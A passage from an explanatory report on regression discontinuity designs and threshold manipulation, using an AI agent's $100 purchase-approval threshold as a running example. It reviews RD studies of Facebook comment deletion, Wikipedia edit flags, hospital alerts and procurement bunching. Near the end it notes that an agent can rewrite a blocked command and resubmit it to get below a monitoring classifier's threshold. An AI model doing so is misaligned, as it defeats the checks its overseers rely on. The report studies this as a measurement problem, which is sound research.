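People can't manipulate a rule they haven't heard of. McCrary notes that there is no manipulation if a program starts the moment it is announced. A vendor that introduced a new threshold without notice could therefore base the comparison on purchases already under way, though there might be few of them.

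### Leaving the record after seeing the prompt

Ishihara and Sawada show that manipulation can spoil the comparison through either precise control or what they call a precise decision. In a precise decision, people learn which side of the cutoff they are on, and some of those on one side then change their score or leave the data.

In the shopping example, suppose the careless users don't adjust any amounts. When a prompt appears, they cancel and buy the item themselves on the shop's website. The data then contain 1,000 purchases below the threshold, 3.8% of them harmful, and 700 above it, 2.0% of them harmful. Approval appears to lower the harm rate by 1.8 percentage points, but the harmful purchases have only moved to the shop's website, where the vendor can't see them. This could happen even if the threshold were secret.

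If the vendor kept the canceled requests in the data, it could measure an outcome like later checking, but not the harm from a purchase the user made elsewhere.

A decision that depends on which side of the cutoff a score falls can cause bias even if the people who make it are a random selection. Ishihara and Sawada use the example of an exam that students may retake if they fail. Suppose 100 students score just above the pass mark and 100 just below, and a random half of all those who fail retake it. Fifty students leave the group just below. Retakers from the whole range of failing scores then join the two groups, say 50 just above the mark and 50 just below. Retakers now make up a third of the 150 students just above the mark and half of the 100 just below. Many of them failed badly the first time, so the group just below is weaker on average, although nobody could choose a score. An agent's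 risk scores have the same problem if users can change a blocked request and submit it again.

Researchers often defend an RD study by arguing that people couldn't precisely control the running variable. Ishihara and Sawada point out that this argument doesn't cover who leaves the data or tries again.

### Testing for a jump in the number of cases

McCrary introduces the density test with a story about a doctor who randomly assigns heart patients to two waiting rooms, planning to give everyone in room A a drug and everyone in room B a placebo. If the patients learn of the plan, many will move to room A, and the doctor could detect this by noticing that room A is crowded.

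The test first sorts cases into a fine histogram in which no bar crosses the cutoff. It then smooths the bars with local linear regression, separately on each side, to estimate the density just above the cutoff (f₊) and just below it (f₋). The estimated jump is

θ = ln f₊ − ln f₋

and its standard error is approximately

√[(24/5) × (1/nh) × (1/f₊ + 1/f₋)]

where n is the number of cases and h the bandwidth. In the example with 1,300 purchases below the line and 700 above, θ is ln(700/1,300) = −0.62. If each band is as wide as the bandwidth and purchases are spread evenly within it, the standard error is 0.10. The estimate is six standard errors from zero, so the test easily detects the manipulation.

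McCrary also applied the test to popular elections to the US House of Representatives and to roll-call votes in the House. He found no significant jump at the winning line in the elections, where nobody can arrange the exact vote share. He did find strong evidence of manipulation in the roll-call votes, where members know each other and can trade support.

Cattaneo and Titiunik describe a simpler method, a binomial test that counts the cases on each side near the cutoff and treats each case as a coin toss. With 2,000 cases, the count on one side would fall between about 956 and 1,044 95% of the time, so 1,300 is far outside the expected range. But this calculation assumes that a case is equally likely to fall on either side. If smaller purchases are more common, a wide band will contain more cases below the cutoff even without manipulation.

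Later tests are mostly designed to assume less about the shape of the density. According to *Testing Density Discontinuity Using Spacings* (Firmin, 2026), McCrary's method requires three continuous derivatives on each side of the cutoff, whereas the widely used test of Cattaneo, Jansson and Ma requires one. Such methods can perform badly if there are spikes near the cutoff, which is a concern for purchase amounts because so many prices end in 99 cents. The test in *Testing Continuity of a Density via g-order statistics* (Bugni and Canay, 2018) takes a fixed number of cases closest to the cutoff and counts how many are on each side, without estimating the density.

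Firmin's own test uses distances. It finds the q-th closest case on each side and calculates

T = (distance from the cutoff to the q-th case below) ÷ (distance between the two q-th cases)

If the density is the same on both sides, T should be close to 0.5. In the shopping example, purchases are packed more tightly below $100, so the q-th case on that side is closer and T is about 0.35. When the density on one side is twice that on the other, Firmin's test detects the jump 5.6 percentage points more often, on average, than the standard version of Bugni and Canay's test across samples of up to 100 nearby cases. Firmin's test still depends on a good choice of q. In one especially difficult simulation, its automatic rule for choosing q produced false alarms 61.6% of the time.

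None of these methods suits a count that takes only a few values, such as the number of blocked actions. *Testing for Manipulation in the Regression Discontinuity Design* (2016) proposes a test for such counts that checks whether the frequency at the threshold fits a smooth pattern in the neighboring frequencies.

### Why a passed test is weak evidence

Suppose the shopping data contained only a tenth as many purchases, 130 below the line and 70 above. The manipulation is just as severe, and the expected bias is still 2.8 points. But the standard error of θ is 0.32, so the jump is 1.9 standard errors from zero, just short of significance at the 5% level, and a researcher could report that the study passed the density test.

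Fitzgerald (2024), in *Manipulation Tests in Regression Discontinuity Design*, objects to this practice because it rewards imprecision. Researchers usually hope to find no manipulation, and a smaller sample makes that result more likely. He recommends an equivalence test, which puts the burden of proof on the researcher. The researcher first chooses the largest density ratio that would be negligible, such as 1.5, and claims that manipulation is negligible only if the whole interval

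θ ± 1.645 × standard error

lies between −ln 1.5 and ln 1.5. With 130 and 70 purchases, the interval runs from about 1.1 to 3.2 times as many purchases below the line as above, so the study clearly fails. Even with equal counts, it would need about 160 purchases on each side to pass. Hartman (2020), in *Equivalence Testing for Regression Discontinuity Designs*, had already proposed tests of this kind, and Fitzgerald adapts them to McCrary's estimate.

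Fitzgerald applied his test to 45 running variables from 36 publications. For more than 44% of them, he couldn't rule out a 50% upward jump in density or the equivalent downward one. The average jump was equivalent to a 26% upward one. The studies' density tests provided much less reassurance than readers probably assumed, though this doesn't prove that manipulation biased the studies.

A ratio of 1.5 is also a generous limit. In the shopping example, it corresponds to 200 careless purchases moving below the line. The rate of harm would then be 4.5% below the line and 2.75% above it, which creates a false benefit of 1.75 percentage points. Fitzgerald suggests that researchers ask independent experts to choose a limit for each study.

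A later version of the paper by Fitzgerald adds a bootstrap method that allows for clustering, as when each user makes many purchases.

### Manipulation in both directions

Manipulation that leaves the counts equal creates no jump in density, so even a very large sample can't reveal it. Suppose that while the 300 careless purchases move below $100, careful users who want the extra check add a small item to 300 of their purchases and move them above it. Each side again has 1,000 purchases. All of those above the line are now from careful users, and 2.0% are harmful. Below the line, 600 are careless and 400 are careful, so 5.6% are harmful. The false benefit has grown to 3.6 points.

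McCrary gives a similar example in which teachers adjust test scores in both directions to put each student where they would do best. Ishihara and Sawada prove that a continuous density does guarantee a valid comparison if all precise manipulation favors the same side and the comparison would have been valid without manipulation. Their result concerns the true density, so a researcher still needs enough data to estimate it well.

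Manipulation around an approval threshold may go in one direction or both, depending on the users. Shoppers who find prompts annoying have a reason to stay below the threshold and little reason to go above it. An employee may want a doubtful purchase to exceed the threshold so that a manager has to approve it and shares the blame. Ishihara and Sawada raise a similar concern about elections on forming a labor union, where either side can object and ask for a new vote if it loses.

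The test of users' past behavior could still reveal the problem in the example with equal counts. Everyone above the line is careful, so how often users had checked in the past would jump at $100.

The density test can also detect a jump when the comparison is sound. If the 300 purchases that moved were a random sample of all those above the line, 3.8% would be harmful on both sides, even though the counts would be 1,300 and 700. Israeli schools may be a real example. A school with 41 students in a grade must split them into two classes, which gives schools an incentive to enroll one more student to reach 41, and researchers have found a jump in density at that point. However, Angrist and colleagues found that students' socioeconomic status was unrelated to the rule after adjusting for a few characteristics. Ishihara and Sawada suggest that the comparison may therefore still be valid, though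 defending it requires more argument than if the density were continuous.

### Estimating how many purchases moved

A density test detects a jump at the cutoff but doesn't directly measure how many purchases moved. Economists estimate that number with bunching estimation, which they developed largely to study how people respond to tax thresholds. They set aside the cases near the cutoff, fit a smooth curve to the rest and extend it across the gap. This curve is the counterfactual density, an estimate of what the distribution would have been without the rule. Cases above the curve on the favorable side are the excess mass, and the shortfall on the other side is the missing mass. In the shopping example, the curve would give 1,000 purchases in each band, so the excess mass and the missing mass are both 300.

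The expected pattern depends on whether the threshold creates a kink or a notch. At a kink, the rate of a charge or reward changes, as when a card adds a 2% fee on spending beyond $100. At a notch, the total burden jumps. An approval threshold is a notch because the full nuisance of the prompt arrives at $100. Someone who wants to spend $101 can avoid the prompt by spending slightly less, so purchases tend to pile up just below the threshold and leave a gap just above it. A kink also gives people a reason to stop at the cutoff, but it doesn't create such a gap.

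The width of the gap can indicate how much people dislike the prompt. Ishihara and Sawada describe a teacher who raises a failing grade if the benefit of a pass outweighs the burden of changing the score, a burden that grows with the distance to the pass mark. A user can similarly lower an order to avoid a prompt. If avoiding the prompt is worth $2 to them and each dollar cut from the order loses them 20 cents in value, they will cut up to $10. With a threshold of $100, purchases between $100 and $110 would disappear. Real users differ, so the gap would fade gradually.

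All of this depends on the counterfactual curve, which is the density without manipulation. *Optimized Partial Identification Bounds for Regression Discontinuity Designs with Manipulation* (Rosenman and Rajkumar, 2019) recommends a method that Diamond and Persson developed for Swedish math grades. It assumes that this density is log-concave, meaning its logarithm never curves upward, so it can have only one peak. The method tries different widths for the manipulated region and keeps the one that gives the best predictions for data left out of the fit. Without some such assumption, a pile-up at $99 could be part of the usual distribution of prices.

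*Identification of Causal Effects with a Bunching Design* (Caetano, Caetano and colleagues, 2025) lists social norms, multiples of 5 or 10 and prices ending in 99 cents among the many causes of bunching. Purchases made before the rule, or by similar users not subject to it, would therefore be a better guide than a smooth curve to what users would spend without the rule. They would also help if users split a $150 order into two of $75, because the excess would then be at $75 and the missing mass at $150, not near $100.

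Caetano and colleagues also use bunching to estimate causal effects. In their data on smoking in pregnancy, 81% of the women smoked no cigarettes. They use the variation in birth weight among those women to correct for other differences between smokers and nonsmokers, and estimate that the first daily cigarette reduces birth weight by about 8 grams. But their method assumes that the effect of the treatment changes smoothly at the bunching point. At an approval threshold, the prompt appears abruptly at that point, so the method can't separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of the amount.

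### Leaving out the cases next to the line

If manipulation occurs only close to the cutoff, an analyst can discard all cases in that range and estimate the jump from the rest. This is often called a donut design because of the hole in the middle of the data. With a $100 cutoff, for instance, the analyst might drop all purchases from $95 to $105, fit a line to the remaining purchases on each side and extend both lines to $100.

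The hole has to include both the amounts people moved to and the amounts they moved from. Suppose the 300 careless purchases all end up at $99 but originally ranged from $100 to $120. Dropping purchases from $98 to $102 would remove the visible pile-up, but careless purchases would still be missing between $102 and $120, so approval would still appear to reduce harm.

A wider hole makes the estimate depend more on the assumption that the lines are straight. If the fitted slope on one side is wrong by 0.1 percentage points per dollar, extending that line across $5 adds an error of 0.5 points, and extending it across $20 adds 2 points. The design also doesn't correct for users who cancel when they see a prompt, because they may cancel at any price above the threshold. It is most useful for checking whether the result depends on a few suspicious cases.

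### Worst-case bounds

An analyst who can't tell which purchases moved can still work out the range of effects that the data allow. In *Bounds on Treatment Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, Gerard, Rokkanen and Rothe (2020) developed a method that assumes one group of cases appears only on the favorable side of the cutoff and the rest would give a valid comparison. The jump in density at the cutoff gives the size of the first group. In the shopping example, that group is 1 − 700/1,300 = 46% of the purchases just below the line, or 600 purchases.

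A fair comparison has to remove 600 purchases from below the line, although only 300 moved there. The other 300 were made by careless users and were below the line from the start, but their counterparts above the line have gone. Removing both groups leaves 700 careful purchases on each side, of which 2.0% are harmful, so the estimated effect is zero. Removing only the 300 that moved would leave 1,000 purchases below the line, with 3.8% harmful compared with 2.0% above, a false benefit of 1.8 points. Ishihara and Sawada use the same kind of matching group to show that their account of manipulation fits Gerard and colleagues' assumptions.

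The analyst doesn't know which 600 purchases to remove, so the method considers the extremes. If all 62 harmful purchases are among those removed, the rate among the remaining 700 is 0%. If none of them are, the rate is 62/700 = 8.9%. Comparing these rates with the 2.0% above the line gives

- lowest effect: 2.0 − 8.9 = −6.9 points
- highest effect: 2.0 − 0 = +2.0 points

Approval could therefore have prevented up to 6.9 points of harm or caused up to 2.0. This range includes the true effect of zero, but it doesn't show whether approval helps. It also covers only purchases that would not be manipulated, and it doesn't estimate the effect of approval on careless users, who have no purchases above the line.

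Bounds can remain wide even if few people manipulate, because harm is rare. If only 30 careless purchases had moved, the analyst would trim 60 of the 1,030 purchases below the line. Only about 40 of those 1,030 are harmful, so all the harmful ones could be among the 60 trimmed, and the effect could be anywhere from −0.5 to +3.7 points. The problem would be smaller for a more common outcome, such as whether the user checks later purchases.

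Further assumptions can narrow the range. Suppose the trimmed purchases are harmful at least as often as those that remain, which seems reasonable when careless users avoid prompts. Then the rate among the remaining 700 is no higher than the overall 4.8%, and the lowest possible effect rises from −6.9 to −2.8 points. Records of past behavior can also narrow the range, because trimming among users with similar habits limits how extreme the possible cases can be.

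Rosenman and Rajkumar offer a different method for running variables that take a limited set of values. They estimate the number of honest cases at each value as the smaller of the observed and counterfactual counts, then search for the highest and lowest effects consistent with those numbers. They assume that the number of honest cases changes smoothly across the cutoff, but in the shopping example it falls from 1,000 to 700, so their method wouldn't remove the 300 careless purchases that never moved.

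Gerard and colleagues used bounds to study how unemployment insurance in Brazil affects the return to formal work. Manipulation had a sizable effect on their estimates, but the bounds were still informative.

Ishihara and Sawada applied their more general bounds to Pop-Eleches and Urquiola's study of Romanian high schools. A central computer assigns students by score, which makes cheating difficult, but students who miss a place at a better school may never take the final exam. Among selective schools, the density of students just below the cutoff was 0.987 times the density just above it. Attending a better school appeared to raise the share of students with above-median grades by 1.4 percentage points, with bounds of 0.5 to 2.8. In towns with only two schools, the density ratio was 0.691. The estimated benefit there was 8.2 percentage points, but the bounds ran from −21.2 to +23.4.

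### Modeling the people who respond

Kubota and Sugasawa (2025), in *Causal Inference Under Threshold Manipulation*, use a statistical model instead of worst cases. They study promotions that reward customers for spending above a threshold, so customers bunch above the line instead of below it. Near the threshold, they treat the distribution of spending y as a mixture:

p(y) = π f(y) + (1 − π) g(y)

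Here π is the share of customers who respond to the threshold, f is the distribution of their spending and g is the distribution for everyone else. The model first estimates g from customers whose spending is far from the threshold. It then extends g into the region near the threshold and estimates π and f from the spending there that g doesn't account for. The effect is the average of f minus the average of g within that region. A second version of the model estimates many customer groups together, so that the estimates for small groups can use information from the others.

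Kubota and Sugasawa tested both versions on simulated data with 100 groups of 50 to 300 customers and a threshold of 50. Scenario A has moderate bunching and similar groups, while scenario B has less bunching and more varied groups.

| Method | Mean absolute error, scenario A | Mean absolute error, scenario B |
|---|---|---|
| RD baseline | 3.31 | 3.50 |
| Mixture model | 0.78 | 1.79 |
| Mixture model with linked groups | 0.33 | 0.37 |

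The linked model had the smallest errors, but its 90% intervals contained the true effect only 84% of the time in scenario A, compared with 91% for the simpler model.

The comparison with RD is unfair. The baseline subtracts the density of spending just below the threshold from the density just above it, while the true effect is a change in average spending. Densities on this scale are normally far below 1, so the baseline is probably little better than a constant estimate of zero. The simulated data also come from the kind of mixture the models assume, which gives the models a further advantage.

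The assumptions are hard to meet in practice. The formulas chosen for f and g must be correct, and the threshold must not affect anyone whose spending falls outside the region around it. A customer who gives up on reaching the threshold and spends much less would violate the second assumption.

Kubota and Sugasawa also applied the linked model to a month-long promotion in Japan with thresholds at 30,000, 50,000 and 70,000 yen. They found that the thresholds raised spending among customers who had previously spent less than the threshold or slightly more than it, but had negative effects among those who had previously spent much more. They suggest that the threshold gave these customers a lower target. But the calculation could produce a negative number even if nobody cut their spending. Among customers who had previously spent much more, g rises across the region around the threshold, so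 its average there is above the threshold. The average of f is close to the threshold, so the difference is negative.

With an approval threshold, a similar model could estimate how much users reduce their purchases to avoid a prompt, but not how the prompt affects their later behavior, because the model's only outcome is the amount spent.

### When bunching is the finding

Bunching is the thing to measure when the aim is to learn whether people avoid approval. A company might want to know how many purchases people keep to $99 because of its $100 rule, or whether the bunching would move if the threshold rose to $200. If it did move, that would be strong evidence that people respond to the rule, since ordinary prices wouldn't change at the same time.

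Bunching alone doesn't prove risk compensation. A user who buys a $99 item to avoid a prompt may just want to save time. The purchase is slightly smaller than it would have been and may be no riskier. Someone who trusted the approval step to catch mistakes would have less reason to avoid it.

A higher rate of harm just below the line wouldn't prove risk compensation either. In the shopping example, that rate rises from 3.8% to 4.8% although no user becomes less careful, because careless purchases make up a larger share of those just below the line. Risk compensation can also happen without any bunching, if users keep buying the same things at the same prices but stop checking them.

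## Studies at classifier-score thresholds on Facebook and Wikipedia

A classifier-score threshold is harder to manipulate than a spending threshold because shoppers can see their order total, while the writer of a Facebook comment can't see the score a classifier gives it. Two groups of researchers have used RD at classifier thresholds to measure how people respond to automated moderation. One studied Facebook comments from 2022, and the other studied Wikipedia edits from 2019 and 2020. The classifiers were older than the models that now check agents' actions, but they were used in the same way, with the system intervening once a score passed a set number.

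### Deleted comments on Facebook

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues studied 412 million public comments that 1.3 million adult US users wrote from June to August 2022. A classifier scored each comment from 0 to 1 on how likely it was to break Facebook's rules on violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments that scored above one threshold, so readers saw them only if they chose to show all comments. It deleted comments that scored above a second, higher threshold and warned their authors. Authors with a recent violation also could not post for a day.

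The design is fuzzy because the score alone didn't determine whether Facebook removed a comment. Facebook removed some comments below the threshold after users reported them, and other systems exempted some comments above it. The researchers took each user's first comment within 0.05 of a threshold. They measured how much the user wrote over the following weeks and, as a measure of rule-breaking, how many of the user's comments Facebook hid or deleted. The table shows the effect of deletion on users with no recent violation, with 95% intervals.

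| Follow-up | Change in comments written | Change in comments hidden or deleted |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | −4.55 (−6.00 to −3.11) | −0.117 (−0.151 to −0.084) |
| 14 days | −5.72 (−9.25 to −2.19) | −0.144 (−0.197 to −0.090) |
| 21 days | −3.95 (−9.38 to 1.48) | −0.196 (−0.270 to −0.123) |
| 28 days | −1.99 (−10.12 to 6.14) | −0.192 (−0.291 to −0.092) |

In the first week, users just below the threshold wrote an average of about 13 comments each, and Facebook hid or deleted about 0.23 comments per user. Deletion therefore cut commenting by roughly a third and rule-breaking by roughly half. Much of the drop in rule-breaking may have come from users commenting less. If they had written a third fewer comments of the same kind, violations would have fallen by about 0.08, two thirds of the 0.117 drop.

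Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that deletion deters rule-breaking for longer than it deters commenting, because by 28 days the effect on commenting had faded and the effect on rule-breaking had not. But the figures are running totals, so they show only that users didn't make up for their early restraint. The 28-day reduction of 0.192 includes the 0.117 from the first week, and the total stopped growing after day 21, so by the fourth week users may have been breaking the rules as often as before. The recovery in commenting is uncertain too, since the 28-day interval runs from 10 fewer comments to 6 more. The rows also describe different groups, with 162,149 users in the first and 60,175 in the last.

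Another weakness is that the outcome depends on Facebook's own moderation, so a user who learned to make the same threat in milder words would appear to have reformed.

Among repeat offenders, deletion cut later violations by 0.28 over 28 days (interval 0.07 to 0.48). The one-day suspension came with the deletion, so this estimate combines their effects.

Deletion also changed the behavior of people who received no warning. In threads that had 20 or fewer comments at the time, it reduced later violations by about 0.95, from an average of 1.5 in threads just below the threshold. The reduction was still 0.88 when the original author's comments were excluded. Other users probably had less to react to. Fear of punishment is an unlikely explanation because they see no sign that Facebook has deleted a comment. In longer threads, the estimates were too imprecise to show an effect in either direction.

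An appendix reports several checks of the design. The number of comments didn't jump significantly at either threshold, as expected if commenters can't see their scores. More convincingly, first-time offenders on the two sides of the deletion threshold differed by an estimated 0.013 violations in the week before the comment. The interval, −0.008 to 0.035, excludes an earlier gap anywhere near the size of the later effect. Slightly wider or narrower bandwidths gave similar results.

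### Hiding without notice

Facebook had normally already hidden comments that scored just below the deletion threshold. The deletion estimate therefore compares deletion and a warning with hiding, not with leaving the comment alone. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that the full effect of deletion could be larger than their estimate. That would require hiding to have an effect of its own at these high scores, and they detected none at the lower threshold, where they could measure it. Over seven days, hiding changed first-time offenders' later violations by +0.007, with an interval from −0.011 to 0.026. The interval rules out a reduction even a tenth as large as the one from deletion.

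Grüning and Katsaros (2026), in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, offer the explanation that Facebook tells authors when it deletes a comment but not when it hides one. They also report two randomized trials, each with 100,000 users, on the neighborhood network Nextdoor. In the first, Nextdoor hid comments only after someone had reported them. This cut views of offensive comments by just 12%, and Grüning and Katsaros found no change in behavior. In the second, Nextdoor hid posts and comments with a toxicity score of 0.70 or more from the newsfeeds of half the users. Those users viewed 95% fewer offensive posts, but they visited, read and wrote about as much as the others, and their own posts were no less offensive.

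The trials are weaker evidence for the explanation than their size suggests. Nextdoor randomized who would see the offensive content, not whose content it would hide, so the trials don't show how authors respond to hiding. The change was also small for most readers. In the second trial's control group, only about one in 1,700 viewed posts was offensive, so a 95% cut removed very little. The explanation is still plausible, because an author who doesn't know that Facebook hid a comment has almost nothing to react to. But on Facebook the warning always came with the deletion, so RD can't separate their effects.

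### Flagged edits on Wikipedia

On Wikipedia, a classifier flags suspicious edits and a person decides what to do, which is closer to a confirmation prompt than Facebook's system, which acts on comments by itself. *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2021) studied Wikipedia's system in 23 language editions from January 2019 to March 2020. A model called ORES estimates the probability that an edit is damaging, and the list of recent changes can then flag the edit in yellow ("maybe damaging"), orange ("likely damaging") or red ("very likely damaging").

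The thresholds differed between editions and changed over time, so the researchers used server logs to find which thresholds applied to each edit. They compared edits with scores within 0.03 of a threshold. Their main outcome was whether another editor reverted (undid) the edit within 48 hours. The table gives their estimates for English Wikipedia as 95% intervals.

| Flag | Edits reverted just below the threshold | Edits reverted just above it |
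|---|---|---|
| Maybe damaging | 5.5–5.8% | 16.8–17.7% |
| Likely damaging | 24.3–25.8% | 46.1–48.7% |
| Very likely damaging | 72.1–73.5% | 79.5–81.0% |

The orange flag nearly doubled the chance of a revert and the yellow flag tripled it. These are averages over all edits, including those nobody saw with a flag, because moderators have to turn the feature on and it hides yellow flags by default. The effect on moderators who do see the flags is probably larger. The result for the red flag is the least reliable because bots on some editions use the public ORES scores to automatically revert edits above the red threshold, and these bots may account for part of the jump.

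TeBlunthuis and colleagues were mainly interested in fairness. Moderators tend to suspect editors who have no account and may overlook equally bad edits by registered users. At the orange threshold, the flag raised the share of edits reverted from 33.5% to 50.2% for unregistered editors and from 15.5% to 44.5% for registered ones, so the gap shrank from 18 points to about 6. The gap also shrank at the yellow threshold, but at the red threshold the flag had a larger effect on unregistered editors. Flags also widened the gap between registered editors with and without a profile page. At the yellow threshold, that gap grew from under 2 points to almost 11, with more reverts for editors without a page.

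The study's other measure of fairness is the controversial revert, a revert that a third editor later undoes. For unregistered editors at the orange threshold, the controversial share of reverts fell from 3.08% to 2.81%. TeBlunthuis and colleagues take this as evidence that flags reduced the false positive rate, meaning the chance that moderators revert a good edit. But flags also caused many more reverts. Together with the revert rates above, these shares imply about 10 controversial reverts per 1,000 edits just below the threshold and 14 just above it. If a controversial revert is a sign of a mistake, the flag made mistakes more common for editors whose edits it marked. Third editors may also have been reluctant to restore a flagged edit, which would lower the controversial share without any gain in accuracy.

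The jump at the threshold doesn't measure how the flags changed moderation overall. TeBlunthuis and colleagues tried to compare Wikipedia before and after the introduction of ORES, but reverts varied too much over time. They question whether designers should use thresholds at all, since a tiny difference in score brings one edit far more scrutiny than another. They point to Huggle, a tool that sorts edits by how likely they are to be damaging. A sorted list may well be fairer, though it would leave no threshold for an RD study.

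### Hospital alerts and notes on X

Hospital alerts about deteriorating patients also prompt professionals to review a case. Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, studied a risk score from 0 to 100 that a Stanford hospital recalculated every 15 minutes. When a patient's score reached 65, their nurse and doctor received an alert to meet and work through a checklist. Alerts reduced the share of patients who needed a rapid response team, a transfer to intensive care or treatment for cardiac arrest by 10.4 percentage points. The confidence interval was wide, from 0.8 to 20.1 points, and it included zero when the bandwidth was above 9 points on the score. The estimated effect on deaths in hospital was close to zero and also imprecise.

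Gallo and colleagues used each patient's highest score as the running variable, although an alert could change later scores. They acknowledge the problem, but found little delay between a patient's first score of 65 or more and the highest one. They also argue that if alerts lowered later scores, the true effect would be larger than their estimate. Hait, who doesn't reanalyze their data, shows that such bias can go either way. If alerts push later scores in only one direction, the bias is

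(relative jump in the density at the threshold) × (difference in untreated risk)

where the difference is between the patients whom this movement adds or removes just above the threshold and those just below it. Gallo and colleagues found no significant jump in density. But with about 950 patients near the threshold, McCrary's formula implies that a density test would miss a jump of a quarter about half the time. If the difference in risk were 20 points, a jump of that size would cause a bias of 5 points, about half the estimated effect.

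Researchers may also need to collect extra data to know what a risk score was when somebody acted on it, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out. TeBlunthuis and colleagues had a log of these scores, but Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford (2025) did not have one for *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X*, since updated with data to June 2026. In Community Notes, users write notes to correct misleading posts, and X publishes a note if its helpfulness score reaches 0.4. They asked whether people were more likely to write a second note if X published their first. Recalculating every past score would have taken too much computing power, so they used final scores and a fuzzy design.

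The researchers estimated that publication raised the chance of a second note by 9.6 percentage points, from about 69%, but the interval ran from −3.3 to 23.5. Publication also exposes a note to many more potential raters, so it may change the final score that serves as the running variable. Under X's rules, a published note keeps its status until its score drops below 0.39, so 78% of notes between 0.39 and 0.40 had been public at some point. The researchers left out all notes within 0.01 of the threshold. An agent that stayed in a stricter mode for a while after one high score would create a similar irregularity, even without manipulation.

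Medical tests are a simpler setting because a patient usually has only one result. *Abnormal Flagging of Prostate Specific Antigen Screening Tests* uses RD at the level where a laboratory marks a result as abnormal, and estimates whether the mark itself leads to more follow-up tests.

### What carries over to agents

The halving of violations on Facebook is a poor guide to what confirmation prompts would do, because deletion is a sanction. A user whose comment is deleted learns that Facebook disapproves and that another violation may bring a suspension. A user who sees a prompt has broken no rule and can approve the action. An earlier randomized trial on Twitter, which Grüning and Katsaros describe, is a closer comparison. Twitter asked people to reconsider offensive replies before sending them. They sent fewer of those replies and later wrote fewer offensive tweets, so a prompt can have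 a lasting effect without punishment.

But the people on Twitter had written the replies themselves. In an agent, the model writes the action, and the user can change it only by giving different instructions or a different task. A study that copied Facebook's outcome and counted later blocked actions would mix the user's response with the model's, because the model may change course after a block that the user never notices. The outcome should be something that only the user does, such as opening a changed file or interrupting the agent.

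In this respect the user is more like a Wikipedia moderator or a hospital nurse than like a commenter. The Wikipedia study gives good evidence that flagging an item makes reviewers more likely to act on it. Users might likewise refuse more actions, including some harmless ones, when an agent marks them as risky. However, neither that study nor the hospital one measured how carefully people reviewed the next unflagged item, where risk compensation would appear.

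Manipulation is also a greater risk with agents. An agent can rewrite a blocked command and try again within seconds, as often as the product allows, so the smooth density on Facebook is weak evidence that agents' scores would be free of manipulation.

Using only the score from the first attempt would help. In Hait's model, a fuzzy design based on that score recovers the true effect if early and late alerts work equally well. But an agent may take hundreds of actions in a session. If most sessions eventually lead to a prompt, a first score just above the threshold barely raises the chance of ever seeing one, and the estimate becomes very imprecise. An analyst could instead measure the user's behavior only until the next prompt, but the first prompt may affect how soon the next one comes.

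Few companies could match the precision of the Facebook study. Its 7-day estimate for first-time offenders, based on 162,149 users, has a margin of error of about 0.034 violations. With 5,000 users and otherwise similar data, the margin would be about 0.19, which is larger than the effect. A more accurate classifier could shrink the usable sample further, because fewer actions would receive scores in the uncertain middle range.

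The result for hiding suggests that silently blocking one of an agent's actions won't, by itself, change the user's behavior. Silent checks could still affect users, who may be less careful because they know a classifier is monitoring the agent.

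## Bunching below approval thresholds in public purchasing

Most governments let officials make small purchases quickly but require more scrutiny above a set value. An AI agent's approval threshold works in much the same way. Unlike a Facebook commenter, a purchasing official knows exactly where the threshold is and often chooses the value that the rule compares with it. Several governments have moved their thresholds. Economists have used the contract records to estimate how many purchases officials shrank, split or gave up to avoid the stricter procedure, and whether avoiding it did any harm.

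### The US threshold rise of 2011

*Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement* (Carril, 2019) studied US federal contracts from fiscal years 2006 to 2016. For contracts below a limit called the simplified acquisition threshold, a contracting officer can ask for a few informal quotations and choose among them. Above it, the officer normally has to write an evaluation plan, have a team score formal proposals, and negotiate with the best-rated firms. Other firms can then protest the decision. The threshold rose from $100,000 to $150,000 at the start of fiscal year 2011.

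Contracts clustered at or just below $100,000 before the change and at or just below $150,000 afterwards. Because the spike moved with the threshold, a preference for round numbers can't alone explain it. Both spikes appeared in 2011, perhaps because officers had already settled some contracts under the old rule. Carril leaves that year out.

To measure the response, Carril had to estimate what purchasing after 2011 would have looked like if the threshold had stayed at $100,000. The earlier years alone don't show this, because federal budgets also changed. Carril therefore sorted contracts into bands $1,000 wide and calculated how much the number in each band changed between 2006–2010 and 2012–2016. The rule shouldn't affect contracts below $50,000 or above $300,000, so a smooth curve through the changes in those bands predicts what would have happened in between:

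counterfactual count = count before 2011 × (1 + predicted change)

For example, if a band near $120,000 held 100 contracts before 2011 and the curve predicts a fall of 10%, the counterfactual count is 90. If the band held 150 contracts afterwards, the higher threshold accounts for 60 of them. Carril also applied the method to two periods in which the threshold didn't move and, as expected, found almost no effect.

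Raising the threshold removed about ten average bands' worth of contracts from below $100,000 and added about three times as many above it. So roughly a third of the added contracts were purchases officers would otherwise have trimmed to fit under $100,000. The other two thirds were additional purchases, about 4,095 a year, or 7.5% of all contracts between $50,000 and $300,000. Carril estimates the extra spending at $546 million a year in the introduction and $526 million in the results, about 9% of spending in that range.

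The old threshold had therefore led officials to abandon thousands of purchases a year, at least as separate contracts. Carril's data exclude framework agreements, which let an agency order repeatedly from approved suppliers and account for about half of federal contract spending. An officer who gave up on a separate $120,000 contract might have placed the order through one of these agreements instead.

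### Testing for split contracts

Splitting contracts could also explain the bunching. An officer who wanted to spend $120,000 under the old rule could have written one contract for $100,000 and another for $20,000. This may not be rare, even though federal rules forbid it and auditors look for it.

Carril tested for purchase splitting by keeping only cases in which an office signed a single contract with a given firm in a fiscal year. The bunching looked almost the same. It also looked much the same among offices that bought a given type of product only once in the year, which rules out most splitting between suppliers. An officer could still pass both tests by dividing a purchase between two fiscal years.

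A third test also covers that case. If splitting caused the bunching, the offices with the most bunching would have signed fewer contracts after the threshold rose, because they could have combined the pieces. Instead, the number of contracts they signed around the two thresholds rose relative to other offices. Some officers probably did split contracts, but splitting can't be the main explanation.

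### Similar buyers with different thresholds in Colombia

When a threshold moves, researchers can compare the same offices before and after the change. In Colombia, they can compare different offices at the same time because the law ties each office's thresholds to its annual budget. *Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement* (Ivars and Olave Cruz, 2025) uses about 116,000 national-level contracts from 2018 to March 2024.

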